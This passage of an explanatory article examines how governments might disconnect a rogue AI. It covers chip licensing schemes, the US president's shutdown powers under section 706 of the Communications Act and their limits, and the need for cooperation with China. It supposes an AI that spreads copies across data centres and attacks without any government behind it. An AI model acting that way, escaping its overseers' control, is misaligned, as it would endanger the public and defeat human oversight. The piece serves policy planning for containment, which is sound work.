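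Chip licensing would need years of preparation. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would not run without valid authorisation, according to Axios. If chips had to renew their licences over the network, cutting the network would eventually stop even a complete copy of the AI on isolated machines. But the think tank says that existing versions need better protection against tampering. Countries would also have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every advanced chip, and chips already in use without it would keep working.

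### What American law allows

An American president who wanted to order a partition would probably rely on section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency, but wire facilities only after proclaiming a war, or a threat of war, that involves the United States.

This distinction is poorly suited to disconnecting a rogue AI. Mobile networks and satellite services use radio, but data centres communicate mainly through fibre-optic cables, which presumably count as wire facilities. In an emergency that did not involve a threat of war, the president could therefore close many connections that people rely on but not the ones that matter most to an AI in a data centre.

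The uncertainty about the attacker in RAND's exercise would also be a legal problem. A president could easily proclaim a threat of war if China had carried out the attack, but if an AI had acted without any government behind it, lawyers could dispute whether a threat of war existed, since the statute does not mention such a case.

Politicians have argued for years about how far these powers extend to the internet. A summary from Rep. Eshoo's office of the *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, a bill to limit the powers, quotes a 2010 Senate report that interpreted section 706 as letting the president take over wire communications and "shut a network down". Congress also considered a separate "internet kill switch" around 2010, but the proposal failed, according to an interview in GBH's *How a century old law could be used to assert presidential control* (2025).

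JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) stresses that a president can use section 706 without asking Congress. But Congress can end the wire powers early by passing a resolution, and otherwise they expire within six months after the war or threat ends. A company that disobeys an order normally faces a fine of at most $5,000, so a president would depend heavily on companies' willingness to cooperate. Companies can also cut connections without an order, as McColo's providers did in 2008.

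The law does not apply to foreign networks. The relevant powers over wire facilities cover only those within American jurisdiction, and the Code of Federal Regulations defines the country's telecommunications resources with the same limit. A president could cut a submarine cable link by ordering a company to close the American end, but could not use such an order to separate two networks in Europe or disconnect a copy of an AI running in Asia from other copies nearby.

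A partition abroad would therefore need other governments to act. Participants in every run of RAND's exercise considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a back channel in place before a crisis. Chinese officials have at least begun to plan for AI emergencies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. If governments could not agree in time, Gruetzemacher thinks the only alternative would be for one country to act inside others, violating their sovereignty.
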